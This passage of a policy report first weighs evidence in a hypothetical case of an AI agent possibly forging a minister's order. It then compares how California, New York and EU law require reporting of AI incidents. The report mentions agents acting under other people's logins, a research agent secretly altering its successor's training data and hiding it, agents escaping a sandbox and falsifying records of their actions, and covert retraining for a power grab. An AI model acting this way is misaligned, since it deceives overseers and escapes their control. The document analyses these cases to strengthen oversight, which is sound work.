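| Agent's log for that night | No human message since 6 p.m. | 1/2 | 33% |
| Approval record | A second agent approved the transfer under a deputy's login | 1 | 33% |
| Older messages, held by the ministry | Three weeks earlier, the minister's account ordered the transfer if a court ruled against the government | 2 | 50% |
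| Fingerprint held by an outsider | The order was already in the log that day | 20 | 95% |
| Sign-in record | The order came from the agent's server, not from the minister's devices | 1/18 | 53% |
| Record of model changes | A month earlier, an engineer's login retrained the model to favour the new account | 10 | 92% |

The order looks damning, but its ratio is only 2 at first because the ministry holds the log. Suppose such an order turns up in 40% of cases with a person behind them. If the agent acted alone, the order must be a forgery, and with an editable log the investigator puts the chance of one at 20%:

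0.40 / 0.20 = 2

The outside fingerprint rules out a forgery made after the event. Only one written into the log three weeks in advance would still fit, which brings the chance down to 1%:

0.40 / 0.01 = 40

The fingerprint has multiplied the strength of the evidence by 20, although the outsider never read a word of the message.

At 95%, many investigators would arrest the minister. The sign-in record then suggests that the agent wrote the order itself, using the minister's account, which brings the odds of a human culprit back to about even. The record of model changes makes a human culprit likely again, but the suspect is now whoever used the engineer's login. That could be the engineer, someone acting for the minister, or a rival who wanted the minister to take the blame. It could also be another agent working under the engineer's name, so the chance of a human culprit is no higher than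 92%.

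## Incident-reporting rules in California, New York and the European Union

The investigator in the emergency-alert case had seven records to compare, but a real government would usually start with whatever the developer told it. As of December 2026, the law seldom requires developers to report the facts that would show whether a model followed a human order or acted alone. California's rules are in force but apply to few incidents, New York's begin on January 1, 2027, and the European Union's are the most detailed but rely partly on a voluntary code.

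### What developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their unauthorised modification or removal, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk";
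- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to produce it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The law defines neither "loss of control" nor "unauthorised". Legislators amended the bill to limit some incident categories to cases of actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy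 and Consumer Protection Committee.

The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to state who instructed the model, or keep the logs that would show it.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a category much closer to the question of who was in charge. Developers had to report certain events if they suggested a risk of critical harm, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists among them a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no longer contains that wording. It has the same four categories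 as California's law and requires the same four pieces of information.

New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. Under Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), that period began with the developer's "determination" that an incident had occurred, so a developer could have delayed reporting by not making a determination. In the final text, the 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

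In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how companies that sign it will meet this duty. Companies that don't sign have the same duty but can meet it in other ways.

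The Code lists misalignment, deception, power-seeking and the autonomous creation or improvement of other AI models among the possible sources of a loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Companies must assess this risk in advance, but loss of control isn't a category of incident that they must report.

| | California | New York | European Union |
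|---|---|---|---|
| **In force in December 2026** | Yes | No, from January 1, 2027 | Yes, since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 under the Act's original timetable |
| **Usual deadline** | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
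| **Imminent risk of death or serious injury** | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate deadline |
| **Recipient** | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

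The Code also requires much more information. The first report covers the chain of events and the model's involvement. The developer must later add a root-cause analysis that includes the inputs that led to the model's harmful outputs, and those inputs could include a human order. Of the three regimes, only the EU's comes close to requiring the most useful evidence, and only from companies that have signed the Code.

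### Two hypothetical events

In one hypothetical case, a chief executive secretly orders an engineer to retrain an unreleased model to favour the executive. In another, at a different company, an agent doing AI research adds data to its successor's training set without being asked and hides the change from staff. Somebody notices each change before anyone is hurt.

| Event | Law | Must the company report it? | Closest category | Who reports to whom |
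|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive's order | California, and New York from 2027 | Probably not | None at first, perhaps deception once the model hides its loyalty from staff | Developer to the state office |
| Executive's order | EU | Unclear | Serious cybersecurity breach, if the change was unauthorised | Provider to the AI Office |
| Model's change to its successor | California, and New York from 2027 | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Deception of the developer | Developer to the state office |
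| Model's change to its successor | EU | Unclear | Serious cybersecurity breach | Provider to the AI Office |

The European answers are unclear because the Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them. A breach that has done no further harm may not qualify as a serious incident. A signatory that already owed a safety report on the model would have another reason to tell the AI Office about either event, because it must update that report when the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds.

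California's deception category is hard to apply to the executive's case because the "developer" is legally the company, and a chief executive normally acts for the company. If the model deceives the safety team on the chief executive's orders, a lawyer could argue that it is deceiving some employees on the developer's behalf. The category is easier to apply to the agent's case, but if the agent had recorded its change openly, there would have been no deception and nothing to report.

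The difference grows if each altered model later runs an emergency phone line and withholds help from a caller, who dies. The agent's company would have to report an unauthorised modification, and probably a loss of control as well. The executive could argue that the retraining was authorised and that the model remained under control, since it did what it was trained to do. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, so California's law might not require a report in the executive's case. EU rules would require a report of the death whether or not a person had ordered the change.

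The definition of catastrophic risk has the same bias. A cyberattack by a model counts if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. If people approved the main steps, as GTG-1002's operators did, the attack might not count even if it caused a billion dollars in damage. A developer therefore has to decide who was in charge before it knows whether it must report, and it may not have to report if it finds that a person was.

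This could distort what governments believe about the two threats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two kinds of event are equally common, and that developers report 60% of those in which a model acted alone and 10% of those that a person directed. The share of reports about models acting alone would be

60 / (60 + 10) ≈ 86%

An investigator who set prior odds from the reports would start at 6 to 1 against human direction when the true odds were even. California's first annual summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

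These rules would not cover some power grabs. The American laws don't count "lawful activity of the federal government" as catastrophic risk, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. None of the rules treats the loss of constitutional government as a harm in itself, so a bloodless coup might produce no reportable incident in California or New York, though in the EU it would probably involve violations of fundamental rights.

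### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody was injured, so only the state's deception category could have applied.

Commentators disagree about why it didn't. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that this exclusion probably didn't apply, because the test was designed to elicit hacking and not this kind of deception. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the law's text better. They are less sure that the agents deceived OpenAI, and they doubt most that the attack demonstrated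 a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July and Snow spoke in early August, before outside investigators reported that agents had falsified some records of their own actions. That finding makes it easier to argue that there was deception, but the question about catastrophic risk remains. Deciding whether the incident was reportable required the kind of evidence that a report is supposed to produce.

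The intrusion has increased pressure for change. California's attorney general announced an investigation, and OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, Ziosi and colleagues were still urging California, in *Trust but Verify* (2026), to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

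### When the suspect is responsible for reporting

All three regimes make the company responsible for reporting. If the chief executive ordered the tampering, the person with the most to lose may decide whether the company reports it and what the report says. California's 15-day deadline runs from the developer's discovery of the incident, which may be when the chief executive gave the order, but nobody else would know that the deadline had started. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter somebody who hoped to control a government.

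California and New York also let the public report incidents, which could help a victim such as Hugging Face. The state offices must review developers' reports but don't have to review the public's. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

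SB 53's strongest whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A safety tester would probably qualify, but the engineer who received the executive's order might not. That engineer would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report legal violations.

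A protected employee can give the attorney general or a federal authority evidence of a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or of any violation of SB 53. The second ground is more useful here, because it doesn't require an injury or even a reportable incident. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by "internal or external parties". An executive who bypassed those protections would probably violate the law, and so would a company that knowingly misled people about its compliance.

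Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for employee disclosures. Officers and directors see the disclosures at least quarterly, except any officer or director the employee accuses. This exception protects an employee who accuses the right person, but if the employee reports only that "somebody has altered the training data", a guilty officer or director would still receive the report.

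If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the company's retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Courts can also issue temporary orders while a case continues. These protections are substantial, but they can't help if an AI system did the retraining and no employee knew.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general labour law. The Act does require large developers to list their owners, which could help investigators work out who benefits from a loyal model. Private companies must name anyone with a stake of at least 5%, but publicly traded companies need only name those with at least 50%, so their lists would rarely identify anyone.

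The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and lets them go straight to the authorities. Signatories to the Code also promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. The EU protection is broader than California's special protection, but the directive would apply to a secret order to retrain a model only if the order breached the Act.

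### Early reports and convenient explanations

Arnold and Llerena want developers to also report incidents that are unexpected, demonstrate advanced capabilities in areas such as hacking, or expose safety and security failures, even if nobody has been harmed. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but developers would no longer have to establish either one first. Developers would then probably have to report both hypothetical events.

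The main objection is that broader duties and short deadlines would require developers to explain incidents before anyone had a sound explanation. The 2026 incidents support this. If the three break-ins that Anthropic had found by July 24 had been reportable, the deadline would have been July 27 under New York's rule and August 8 under California's. Officials would have received Anthropic's original explanation, which it revised in September. In both states, a developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to.

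A company may also prefer a particular explanation. Blaming a human attacker makes the company look like a victim, while blaming a malfunction protects an executive who gave an order. The RAISE Act preserves a large developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as letting companies hedge about what they and third parties controlled. Companies need some such right because another party is sometimes responsible. But more reports would also put more untested explanations in government files, and officials might treat the first one they received as established.

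This is a good reason not to demand a cause within 72 hours, but a weak reason to delay the report. When a full report would interfere with the response to an incident, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report later. The Code already works similarly, with updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. An early notice could give the time, the systems involved and the account that acted, without stating a cause. To be useful in a suspected power grab, the notice would also have to trigger a duty to preserve the instructions and training records where the company's leaders couldn't alter them.

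New York may be able to do some of this without another statute. The RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements, including for information that emerges after an incident, so the office could ask who or what instructed the model and who approved the latest change to its weights. A guilty executive could still lie, but the false answer would be on file outside the company, and investigators could compare it with the logs.
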